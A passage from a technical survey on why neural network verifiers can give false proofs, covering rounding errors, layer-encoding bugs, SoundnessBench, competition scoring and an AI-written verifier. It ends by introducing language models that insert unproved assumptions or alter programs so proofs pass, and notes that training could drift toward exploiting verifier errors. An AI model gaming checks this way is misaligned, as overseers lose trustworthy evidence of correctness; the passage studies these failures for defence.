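The remaining test, whether a matrix is positive semidefinite, also runs in floating point, but a theorem bounds its rounding error. For matrices with up to 1,000 rows and entries around 1, the correction is at most 10⁻¹⁰, compared with about 10⁻⁵ for sδ. Martin-Dorel and Roux proved the whole procedure correct in the proof assistant Coq. *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* (Roux, 2025) reports that the resulting tool takes 0.46 seconds to prove that a polynomial more than 80 lines long is never negative. Roux notes that the solver's matrix is often too close to the limit to pass, so the method requires a margin in the problem it gives the solver. The method usually cannot prove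 inequalities that hold with no margin, or equations such as y = 2x + r² − r; both need exact arithmetic.

Rounding errors can also make the eigenvalue test for an equilibrium give the wrong answer. *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control* (Katsamaki and Rouillier, 2026) gives a polynomial of degree ten whose roots, which correspond to the eigenvalues, all have real part −0.0005. A standard 64-bit calculation found a root with real part +0.00007 and so classified a stable system as unstable.

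Mistakes also occur in the dangerous direction. On a set of 272 systems, Katsamaki and Rouillier compared two routines for computing a system's largest amplification over all frequencies. One sometimes returned a large finite value when the true value was infinite, and the other returned infinity when the true value was finite. For the polynomial of degree ten, interval arithmetic with 53 binary digits determined the signs of only four of the ten quantities in an alternative stability test. With 212 digits it determined all ten signs and proved stability.

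### Does it matter if an adversary built the network?

Networks trained in the usual way are unlikely to contain sums in which numbers near 2⁵³ cancel, and few people need a proof about an image dimmed until the proof barely succeeds. A rounding error of 10⁻⁷ seldom matters for a controller from a known source whose conditions hold by a wide margin.

If the proof holds only for networks that nobody designed to deceive the verifier, users still have to trust the learner. Jia and Rinard describe a realistic case in which someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. Bad certificates can also arise without an adversary, as the false sum-of-squares invariants produced by an ordinary solver show. A synthesis loop stops at the first candidate that passes, so a certificate may satisfy its conditions only narrowly, and training could in principle drift towards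 candidates that exploit the verifier's errors.

How much protection a user needs therefore depends on where the network comes from. For a trusted source, a margin larger than a proven bound on the rounding error is enough. For an untrusted one, the proof has to cover the arithmetic of the deployed network, and tools differ in how far they do so, even if they contain no programming errors:

| Check | What a positive verdict establishes | What remains open |
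|---|---|---|
| Solver in ordinary floating point | nothing with certainty | errors in the solver and in the deployed network |
| Intervals rounded outward | the claim for the real-valued network | deployment with another order or precision |
| Exact arithmetic | the claim for the real-valued network or polynomial | rounding in the deployed program |
| Floating-point sum-of-squares check with a proven error bound | that the polynomial is never negative | rounding in the deployed program |
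| Exact check of a quantized network | the claim for the deployed network, if it uses the same arithmetic | deployment with different arithmetic |

Tools claimed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic usually belong in the second row. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations varies, and they dispute the ERAN manual's explicit claim that ERAN is. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations of a network such a tool's results cover.

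A quantized network, the last row of the table, restricts weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If both are multiples of 1/16, every product, and so every sum of products, is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the computer's error in a sum stays below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value, whatever the order of additions. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones.

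## Errors in how verifiers encode networks

A verifier with perfect arithmetic can still return a false proof if its code misrepresents the network. Verifiers translate each layer into bounds or constraints, and a mistake in translating one type of layer can affect any proof about a network that contains that type.

### How a layer becomes bounds or constraints

Many bound propagation tools replace a ReLU unit with two straight lines and assume only that its output lies between them. If the input z ranges from −1 to 3, the lower line can be 0, and the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which matches the true output at both ends of the range. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the encoding allows any value from 0 to 0.75. The extra values may prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one. The encoding is unsound only if it leaves out an output that the unit can produce.

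Tools that use optimization solvers often encode the unit exactly, with an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u and the output is y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

A verifier can encode a ReLU y = max(0, z) for a mixed-integer solver with a binary variable a, bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, and the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0, but they are correct only if l and u are. Suppose a mistake in an earlier layer gives u = 2, although z can reach 3. No y then satisfies the constraints when z is above 2, so they exclude every input that produces such a z. If all the counterexamples are among those inputs, the solver correctly returns "unsat" for the constraints it received, and the verifier reports a false proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN gives a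 solver the bounds from its own propagation when the network is small enough.

### Average pooling in auto_LiRPA

An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of the values in each window. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is the distance it moves between outputs. The windows sit side by side if the stride equals the kernel size and overlap if it is smaller.

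The library auto_LiRPA computes linear bounds for networks written in PyTorch, and the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both rely on it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that the library treated the stride of an average-pooling layer as equal to its kernel size. When the two differed, it silently gave wrong bounds, and both verifiers inherited the error.

A one-dimensional example shows how such a mistake can go unnoticed. Six inputs x₁ to x₆ enter a pooling layer with kernel size 3 and stride 2, so the windows are (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (x₃, x₄, x₅). A verifier that assumes a stride of 3 uses (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (x₄, x₅, x₆). Both versions have two outputs, so the next layer fits either way and no error message appears. Now let x₃ vary between −1 and 1, fix the other inputs at 1, and let the network's output be the sum of the two averages minus 1. The claim is that this output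 is always positive:

| | Second average | Network output | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | (x₃ + 2)/3 | (2x₃ + 1)/3 | −1/3 |
| Network the verifier assumes | 1 | (x₃ + 2)/3 | 1/3 |

The verifier proves the claim even though it is false whenever x₃ is −1/2 or less. Splitting the range of x₃ into smaller pieces doesn't help, because it only tightens the bounds on the wrong function.

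The same mistake can make the verifier fail to prove a true claim. The first average minus the second is always 0 in the real network but falls as low as −2/3 in the one the verifier assumes, so the verifier could not prove that the difference stays above −0.5. The effect depends on the weights after the pooling layer, so a verifier with this bug can give correct answers on many networks.

### How SoundnessBench hides a counterexample

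Many verifiers begin with a quick attack that runs the real network to look for a counterexample. In the example above, an attack would soon find x₃ = −1, so the faulty bounds would not affect the result. A test for faulty bounds therefore needs a false claim whose counterexamples are too hard for attacks to find. An ordinary benchmark may contain such claims, but nobody knows which ones they are.

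Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench by training networks to have counterexamples of this kind. They started from random inputs with random labels and put a box around each input, in which every coordinate may change by up to ε (0.2 or 0.5). The claim to verify is that the network gives the input's assigned label everywhere in the box. For half of the inputs, they chose a random point near a corner of the box, where every coordinate has changed by at least 98% of ε, and trained the network to give a wrong label there. These instances are "unverifiable" because the claim is false. They added no such point for the other half, so that developers cannot assume that every claim in the set is false.

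The training loss adds two parts that pull against each other:

- The margin loss applies at the planted points. It is max(0, s − s′ + 0.01), where s is the score of the right label and s′ that of the wrong one, so it stops pushing once the wrong label leads by 0.01. The usual classification loss would keep widening the lead, which makes the planted point easier for attacks to find.
- The adversarial loss applies to the whole box. In each pass through the data, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the input in small steps towards a wrong answer, and the network learns to give the right label at the point where the attack ends.

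Training only on the latest attack didn't work, because correcting the network at one point often made it wrong at points from earlier passes. Zhou and colleagues therefore average the adversarial loss over the attacks from the last 300 passes. In tests on four versions of a small convolutional network, with ten planted points each, no point stayed hidden when they averaged over only one or ten passes. With 300 passes, between 5.8 and 10 stayed hidden on average. Without the margin loss, the average was at most 1.2.

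After training, they attacked every box again with a much stronger version of PGD and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, and discarded a planted point if either attack found a counterexample in its box. Of 260 planted points, ten in each of 26 models, 206 remained. The models cover nine architectures, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In 22 models, at least seven of the ten points remained. One average-pooling model had none left, so it can't be used as a test.

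### False proofs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on these models, with a limit of 100 seconds per claim. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can split a problem either by whether units are on or off or by dividing the input region, so the table gives two numbers for each, in that order. Every proof counted here is false:

| Model | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
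|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh units, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly verified up to 100% of the unverifiable average-pooling instances, though one of the 100% figures is based on a single instance and the other on nine. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 90% and 100% of the unverifiable transformer instances, and 100% in one of the two Tanh settings. It had also earned an unsound 100% on a vision-transformer benchmark in that year's competition. The verifiers produced no false proofs on the other models.

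PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs. This is weak evidence that they are sound on the architectures in the table, because neither tool supports the vision transformers and neither proved any claim on the average-pooling or Tanh models, even among the instances without a planted point. The evidence is better for the plain convolutional networks with one convolutional layer. PyRAT proved 25% of those instances without a planted point and Marabou 2024 proved 45%, and neither gave a false proof on any of the 36 unverifiable ones.

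Zhou and colleagues traced the average-pooling errors to the stride assumption and gave their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who fixed the library. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have adopted the fix. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming solver. Marabou 2024 showed no errors, but this doesn't show that the fault is gone, because that version either doesn't support the affected architectures or proved nothing on them.

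### What planted counterexamples can miss

The networks in SoundnessBench are small, with 10 to 75 inputs. Zhou and colleagues kept them small because a verifier that runs out of time on a large network provides no evidence about its soundness. But the benchmark would not detect a fault that appears only in large networks or in a type of layer it lacks.

The planted points are also very close to the decision boundary. In two models that Zhou and colleagues measured, the nearest input with the right label was on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away. If the wrongly labelled region in the first model were a cube reaching 0.00026 in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the 25-dimensional box, which explains why attacks miss it. Despite these small distances, rounding did not cause the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, because the average-pooling errors have a different, known cause.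 Rounding also seems unlikely to have caused Marabou's, because training aims to give the wrong label a lead of 0.01, 100 times the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ that the 2026 competition allows for borderline counterexamples.

A verifier can also be badly broken and still pass the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one test, they shrank the input region and the bounds on intermediate layers by a chosen fraction. No false proof appeared until the fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the model and the tool. Shrinking the region by just over 2% excludes the planted point, so the tools were unsound at fractions far below that. Presumably their bounds were still too loose to complete a proof within the time limit. In another test, the tools skipped a random share of the pieces they had split the problem into, and the first false proof appeared only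 when they skipped 38% to 45%.

As attacks improve, they may also find the planted counterexamples before the verifier computes any bounds, so Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks whenever a stronger attack appears. The version of the benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team entered in the 2025 competition no longer hides which instances have counterexamples, because its published description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, states that they all do. This version can still catch accidental bugs, but a tool that never reports a proof would pass.

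### Agreement between tools that share code

Another way to test verifiers is to run several on the same problem and look for disagreement. Xie and Zhang (2022) automated this in *DeepGalaxy* by randomly changing the weights of a small digit classifier and the constants in its specification. They ran Marabou, ERAN and Neurify on the altered problems and counted any crash or disagreement as a bug. They reported five bugs. The developers confirmed two, both in ERAN, and fixed one.

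The average-pooling error shows the weakness of checking one verifier against another. When α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT split by units, each "proved" the same ten false claims, so comparing their results would not have exposed the error. Their agreement was no more reliable than a single run of auto_LiRPA, the library they share. Tools can also share a solver. Ladner and colleagues list a Gurobi licence as a requirement for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, so a fault in Gurobi could affect both. Two tools provide independent evidence only if they share no code for the layers in question.

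### Problems with known answers

Problems with known answers can test a verifier without a second tool. Kaulen and colleagues describe one such benchmark, SAT ReLU, from the 2025 competition. It starts from 100 random logical formulas, half of which can be satisfied, and turns each into a small ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Unlike SoundnessBench, the benchmark also checks whether a verifier wrongly rejects true claims.

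*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents 225 problems in which the claim to be verified is true. In some of them, the right label's score contains differences such as ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c. Such a difference is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two units separately may not be able to prove this. Five verifiers gave eight false counterexamples in total, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these to numerical tolerances.

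The labels for the 22 polynomial networks in their set are based on a numerical search from 50 random starting points that found no counterexample. These labels are not proofs, because a finite search can miss a counterexample, just as checking a barrier function at sampled states can miss a violation.

The false proof came from a separate test. For some small networks, the researchers had computed the exact size of the smallest change that alters the label, so they could make the robustness claim false by setting ε slightly above it. One verifier, which they do not name, still returned "unsat" on some of these problems, meaning that no such change existed within ε. The fault was in how it handled "or" conditions. A classifier with ten labels violates robustness if any of the nine wrong labels can overtake the right one. A preliminary step in the verifier checked these cases one after another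 but returned only the result of the last. If label 3 could overtake the right label and the last label could not, the answer was "unsat". The developers accepted a fix under which the step returns "unsat" only after it has ruled out every case.

### Checking layers instead of verdicts

The tests described so far check only the verifier's final verdict. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier ACT also runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed. A value outside the bounds proves that the bounds are wrong, even if the final verdict is not.

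In the pooling example, this check finds the error easily. The faulty verifier bounds the second average at exactly 1, but the true value is (x₃ + 2)/3, so every sample with x₃ below 1 exposes the error at the layer where it occurs. Half of the samples would expose it at the network's output, where the computed range is 1/3 to 1. A test that relied on false proofs could catch the error only with a false claim that the attack failed to refute.

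Samples that stay within the bounds do not prove the bounds correct, and the check cannot detect a verifier that computes correct bounds but skips part of the region or combines its results wrongly, as in the "or" bug. The sampled runs should use the original network file. If they use the verifier's converted copy, a conversion error affects both sides of the comparison.

A stricter approach is to prove the rule for each type of layer. For the ReLU rule above, an SMT solver searches for values of l, u and z that put the true output outside the two lines. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) provides a language for writing such rules and checks them automatically. The researchers tested it by inserting random errors into existing rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus or an upper bound with a lower one. It detected errors in every type of layer operation, usually in under a second for the basic ones.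 For example, if an error changes the upper line from u(z − l)/(u − l) to u(z + l)/(u − l), then l = −1, u = 3 and z = 3 give an upper bound of 1.5, although the true output is 3. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes proofs of this kind that cover all networks up to a chosen size.

Such a proof might not have caught the pooling bug. A rule for average pooling with equal stride and kernel size can be correct, and the error was applying it to layers where the two differ. The proof helps only if it covers every stride the code accepts, or if the code rejects the others.

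### Shrinking a network that triggers a bug

Finding the cause of a wrong verdict means searching a network that may have thousands of units. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of this work. The tool starts from a problem on which two verifiers disagree. One verifier must have reported a counterexample, so running the network on it shows which verifier is wrong. The tool then simplifies the network step by step, keeping each change only if the verifiers still disagree or the faulty one returns an invalid counterexample.

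The most effective step removes the ReLU units of a whole layer. Units that are on at the counterexample pass their input through unchanged, and units that are off output 0, so the layer merges with the next one. The simplified network gives exactly the same output at the counterexample. Another step merges pairs of units within a layer.

The tool removed an average of 96.8% of the network's units when run on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, which involved Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum. One network shrank from 1,306 units to 11. A change made while shrinking a network can lead the faulty verifier to answer correctly and the other to answer wrongly. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely and suggest using several reference verifiers that must all agree.

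Zhou and colleagues point out that DelBugV needs a known wrong answer to start from, and that proof production makes verdicts checkable only for the verifier it is added to. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), for example, adds it to Marabou. With only α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT available, DelBugV would have had nothing to work on, because the two agreed. A planted counterexample could replace the second verifier. Each time DelBugV shrinks the network, running the smaller network at the planted point shows whether the claim is still false. If it is, and the verifier still reports a proof, the bug is still there.

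## Wrong verdicts in the neural network verification competition

Researchers have entered their verifiers in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. Because the competition runs many tools on the same problems, disagreements between their results expose some wrong verdicts that the user of a single tool would not notice. The scoring rules largely determine which wrong verdicts are found.

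### Scoring and the burden of proof

Each question consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. Under the rules described in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the claim or finds a counterexample, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. A timeout, a crash or "unknown" earns no points. The organizers add up each tool's points on each benchmark, which is a set of related questions, and scale them so that the best tool gets 100. A tool with a negative total gets 0 for that benchmark.

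The organizers usually don't know whether a property holds. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it by submitting the offending input. The organizers run the network on that input themselves and ignore the output the tool reported. If the property fails there, every tool that answered "holds" loses 150 points. A tool that answers "holds" submits no evidence, although the organizers would like to require proofs eventually. Its answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

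A tool that guesses "holds" on a claim it cannot settle gains 10 points if nobody refutes the guess and loses 150 if somebody does, so guessing raises its expected score whenever the chance of refutation is below 1 in 16. That chance is close to zero on some benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that, in 2026, four of the 24 regular benchmarks contained 484 claims in total, and no tool found a valid counterexample to any of them.

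In 2026, a program that answered "holds" to every question would have scored the full 100 points on each of those four benchmarks, a combined 77 or so on two others where few claims were false, and 0 on the rest. Its total of about 477 would have beaten two of the 13 real entrants.

### Marabou's perfect score in 2023

In ViT, one of those four benchmarks, tools must determine whether two small vision transformers keep their labels when each pixel of a photograph changes by at most 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample and those for which a simple method could already prove that the label holds. The remaining 200 problems are hard, and there is almost no chance of refuting a false proof of one.

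In the 2023 competition Marabou scored 100% on the ViT benchmark, and no other tool's results contradicted this. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on these networks, as Brix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Marabou calculated bounds and then passed the remaining problem to the Gurobi solver, which could return "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on problems where the developers expected a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues later confirmed the fault with planted counterexamples.

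The published description of ViT now includes a warning that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems. The same team's CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately keeps questions with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, so that incorrect "holds" verdicts can be caught.

In 2026 another tool, ACT, answered "holds" on all 200 ViT questions, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and the next best tool on 111. ACT was not generally stronger, since on CIFAR-100 it proved 35 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 127. Nobody has refuted any of ACT's 200 answers, and its method may happen to suit these networks. ACT also compares its bounds with sampled runs, which catches some errors. But Marabou's score looked just as good in 2023, and the competition cannot distinguish the two cases.

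### What the counts of incorrect results include

Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice, once with an exact check of counterexamples and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of penalties in the regular track. A dash means that the tool did not enter that year:

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
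| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 |

These counts combine tools that proved a false claim with tools that reported a violation but submitted a faulty counterexample. The organizers list both under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. A false proof is the more serious error because it can put an unsafe network into use, while a faulty counterexample wastes somebody's time.

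Nearly all of Agate's 955 penalties are of the harmless kind. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organizers accepted no counterexamples from Agate on any benchmark. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers, Agate collected 661 penalties, and α,β-CROWN found 662 counterexamples. The bug cannot explain all the penalties, because at least 14 fell on claims that α,β-CROWN proved. Agate's own parser for the specification files also could not handle strict inequalities.

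Any verifier that misreads a specification file may correctly prove a claim other than the intended one. Ladner and colleagues write that the old specification format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 of the format, introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

NeuralSAT and nnenum also received most of their 2026 penalties on safeNLP, 86 and 54 respectively. The published totals suggest that these penalties, too, were for rejected counterexamples. In 2025 NeuralSAT found 645 of the 647 known counterexamples on this benchmark without a penalty. In 2026 the organizers accepted 573 of its counterexamples, and adding the 86 gives 659 out of 662. If the 86 were false proofs, NeuralSAT would have become much worse at finding counterexamples within a year. The same sum for nnenum gives 633,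 compared with 636 the year before. This evidence is circumstantial, and some of the penalties may have been for false proofs.

The causes of the penalties are harder to determine for smaller entries. ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, were for claims that several other tools proved, so ACT must have submitted faulty counterexamples. Its other seven came from a benchmark on distorted handwritten digits, where eight claims were false and ACT received credit for one counterexample. Either it submitted seven faulty counterexamples there or it wrongly reported seven false claims as proved.

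### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

In 2025, the organizers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples violated the claim on the machine where the tool found them but not on the organizers' machine, because the two machines rounded differently. The organizers therefore published two sets of results and used the exact check for the official ranking.

The tolerance added 433 penalties, and every one of them fell on a tool that had answered "holds":

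- SobolBox received 382 more, all on safeNLP;
- NNV received 19 on CIFAR-100;
- CORA received 18 and NeuralSAT 12 on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples;
- PyRAT received 2 on a benchmark about small camera movements.

Under the exact check, two tools sometimes both earned points for contradictory answers to the same question. On safeNLP, which had 1,080 questions, α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 counterexamples and SobolBox for 795 "holds" verdicts, so both received credit for contradictory answers on at least 362 questions. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first with 190 "holds" verdicts out of 200, although α,β-CROWN had found 29 counterexamples. With the tolerance, NNV's score on CIFAR-100 fell from 100 to 0.

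Some of the 433 were certainly wrong. Every claim in the 2025 SoundnessBench was false, so the 30 proofs by CORA and NeuralSAT were wrong at any tolerance, yet they still earned points in the official ranking. SobolBox bases its "holds" verdicts on samples, but 1,122 of them were accepted under the exact check, more than for PyRAT, which calculates guaranteed bounds.

The 19 verdicts from NNV and the 2 from PyRAT are less clear. If the right label's smallest lead in the region is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the claim is true, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ still allows a "counterexample". PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding errors, so it may have been right both times. NNV's 19 may have come from its statistical mode.

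The choice of check affected the ranking only by swapping NNV and nnenum in fifth and sixth place. SobolBox's 382 extra penalties lowered its safeNLP points from 6,950 to −54,170, but a negative total counts as 0, so its overall score fell only from 593 to 529.

### The 2026 rule

Ladner and colleagues explain that a general tolerance relaxes the conditions of the question, so a true claim can become false, and two contradictory answers can both be right in some sense. For 2026 the organizers allowed a tolerance only on the output. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organizers compute its output by running the network on a CPU with a fixed version of the standard software. If the output violates the claim exactly, the counterexample is fully valid. If it misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its 10 points, but the counterexample cannot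 be used to penalize a tool that answered "holds".

For a classifier, what matters is how far the right label still leads on the organizers' machine at the submitted input. A negative lead means that the network gets the label wrong:

| Lead of the right label | Refutes a proof, 2025 exact | Refutes a proof, 2025 tolerance | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0000005 | yes | yes | 10 points, refutes a proof |
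| 0.0000005 | no | yes | 10 points, refutes nothing |
| 0.00005 | no | no | 10 points, refutes nothing |
| 0.0005 | no | no | −150 points |

The rule protects sound verifiers from losing points over someone else's rounding error, but it also protects unsound ones. If the counterexamples behind the 433 extra penalties of 2025 recurred and missed by the same tiny amounts, they would no longer count as refutations, and the 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench would earn points again.

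Two tools can give contradictory answers and both receive full marks. A 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control had 50 claims. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them and found counterexamples to the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, and none of the three tools received a penalty. Since 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples add up to more than 50, at least one claim was counted as both proved and violated, presumably because the counterexample was within the tolerance.

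The strict condition on inputs also means that a tool now loses 150 points if it finds a real counterexample at the edge of the region but rounds it slightly outward when writing the file. This may have happened to NeuralSAT and nnenum on safeNLP. The organizers concede that their reference run is a rounded calculation too, so fixing the software version makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the implementation.

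### cersyve: learned safety certificates

One benchmark, cersyve, consists of neural safety certificates of the kind these pipelines produce, each for a control system with two to six state variables. The network in each question combines the certificate with the system's dynamics, constraints and controller, so an ordinary neural network verifier can handle the whole problem. The verifier has to show that the certificate respects the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the certified set. It must show this for the entire bounded state space, whereas most other benchmarks cover a small region around one input.

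Of the 12 certificates, six are valid and six are not, going by α,β-CROWN's answers in both years:

| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| CORA | 6 | 5, one penalty | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | – | – | 3 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
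| SuperSimple | – | – | 0 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| nnenum | – | – | 0 | 3, one penalty |

CORA was penalized in 2025 for its result on one of the six invalid certificates. Either it answered "holds", accepting a learned certificate that does not establish safety, or it rejected the certificate but submitted an invalid counterexample. The published totals do not show which. The penalty lowered CORA's score from 110 points to −40, moving it from second place on this benchmark to last.

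The invalid certificates were easy to refute. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, found all six counterexamples with a standard gradient attack, and SobolBox found them by sampling. A certificate that fails only in a tiny part of the state space would be a harder test of soundness, but none of the 12 appears to be of this kind.

As with LSNC-ReLU, a "holds" verdict applies only to the dynamics inside the network file.

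### SAT ReLU: questions with known answers

SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, so the organizers know the answers in advance. Each network takes one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its output should indicate a violation only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the inputs make the formula true.

ReLU units can both restrict inputs to 0 or 1 and test whether a formula is true. The function x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so if its sum over all the variables is at most 0, every input is 0 or 1. For a clause such as "a or b or not c", ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. One minus the sum of these terms over all clauses equals 1 exactly when the formula is true.

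α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT answered all 100 questions correctly in both years, as did CORA in 2025 and Bright and Vibecheck in 2026. No tool could have got there by always giving the same answer.

In 2025, SobolBox received 33 penalties on this benchmark, with 10 accepted counterexamples and no accepted proofs. The penalties were almost certainly for counterexamples whose inputs were not close enough to 0 or 1, because if SobolBox had been answering "holds" on satisfiable formulas, it would presumably have done so on some unsatisfiable ones too and earned points for them. The 2026 version rounds its samples to whole numbers on such problems, and it found 49 of the 50 counterexamples without a penalty.

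Two cases from 2026 remain unresolved. CORA proved all 50 true claims and found 49 counterexamples, so its one penalty was on a satisfiable formula, but the penalty could be for a false proof or an invalid counterexample. SuperSimple's 14 penalties could also be for either error.

The organizers don't yet score tools against the known answers, though the reports for both years mention the idea. Doing so would have made little difference here, because several tools found all 50 counterexamples, which would have refuted any false proof. The networks have a single hidden layer of ReLU units, so a tool with Marabou's fault on transformers could still answer every question correctly.

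### Vibecheck, a verifier written mostly by AI

Language models normally serve as learners in these pipelines, but in 2026 one wrote most of a verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. Bak also co-wrote the competition report. The tool combines bound propagation, exact optimization and its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs.

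Vibecheck came second of 13, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. It settled 3,108 questions in the regular track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN and 2,679 for third-placed PyRAT. It also came second in the extended track. It received no penalty in either track, while α,β-CROWN received one.

The organizers ran each of its 1,161 counterexamples in the regular track, so those are well supported. Its 1,947 proofs have weaker support, because a proof counts as correct until somebody refutes it. For the 375 proofs on the four benchmarks where nobody found any counterexample, the absence of penalties is not evidence that those proofs are correct.

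The other benchmarks contained well over a thousand false claims, and Vibecheck was not penalized for proving any of them. This is better evidence, but an attack refutes most of these claims within seconds, before faulty bounds could affect the verdict.

Vibecheck never proved more claims than α,β-CROWN on any regular benchmark, which gives some reassurance about its proofs. However, the two tools are not fully independent, since Vibecheck tightens its bounds with a method modelled on α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, and both use Gurobi. ACT's 200 proofs on ViT stand out because α,β-CROWN proved fewer claims there.

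The most informative results are on the two benchmarks built to test soundness. Vibecheck answered all 100 SAT ReLU questions correctly. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, which mixes true and false claims, it found 39 counterexamples and proved 14 claims. Four other tools also proved 14. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the year on the same benchmark, which the tool's developers had proposed.

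## Inserted assumptions and edited programs in proofs by language models

A bug-free verifier can still accept a worthless proof if its input contains unproved assumptions or describes a different program from the intended one. Language models have caused both problems, because they often return the program, its specification and the proof together in one file.

Most of the documented cases involve Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, or Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust. In both, a function's contract lists its preconditions after the keyword "requires" and its postconditions after "ensures". An SMT solver tries to prove that the code meets the contract, but it usually needs annotations, such as loop invariants, intermediate assertions and lemmas. In the standard task, a model receives the code and the contract and should add only annotations. A wrong annotation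 normally does no harm, because the verifier has to prove it before using it.

### Facts that a verifier accepts without proof

Both languages also have ways to declare a fact without proving it:

| Form | Language | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `assume` | Dafny, Verus | the verifier takes the stated fact as true from that point on |
| `admit` | Verus | the verifier accepts the current goal |
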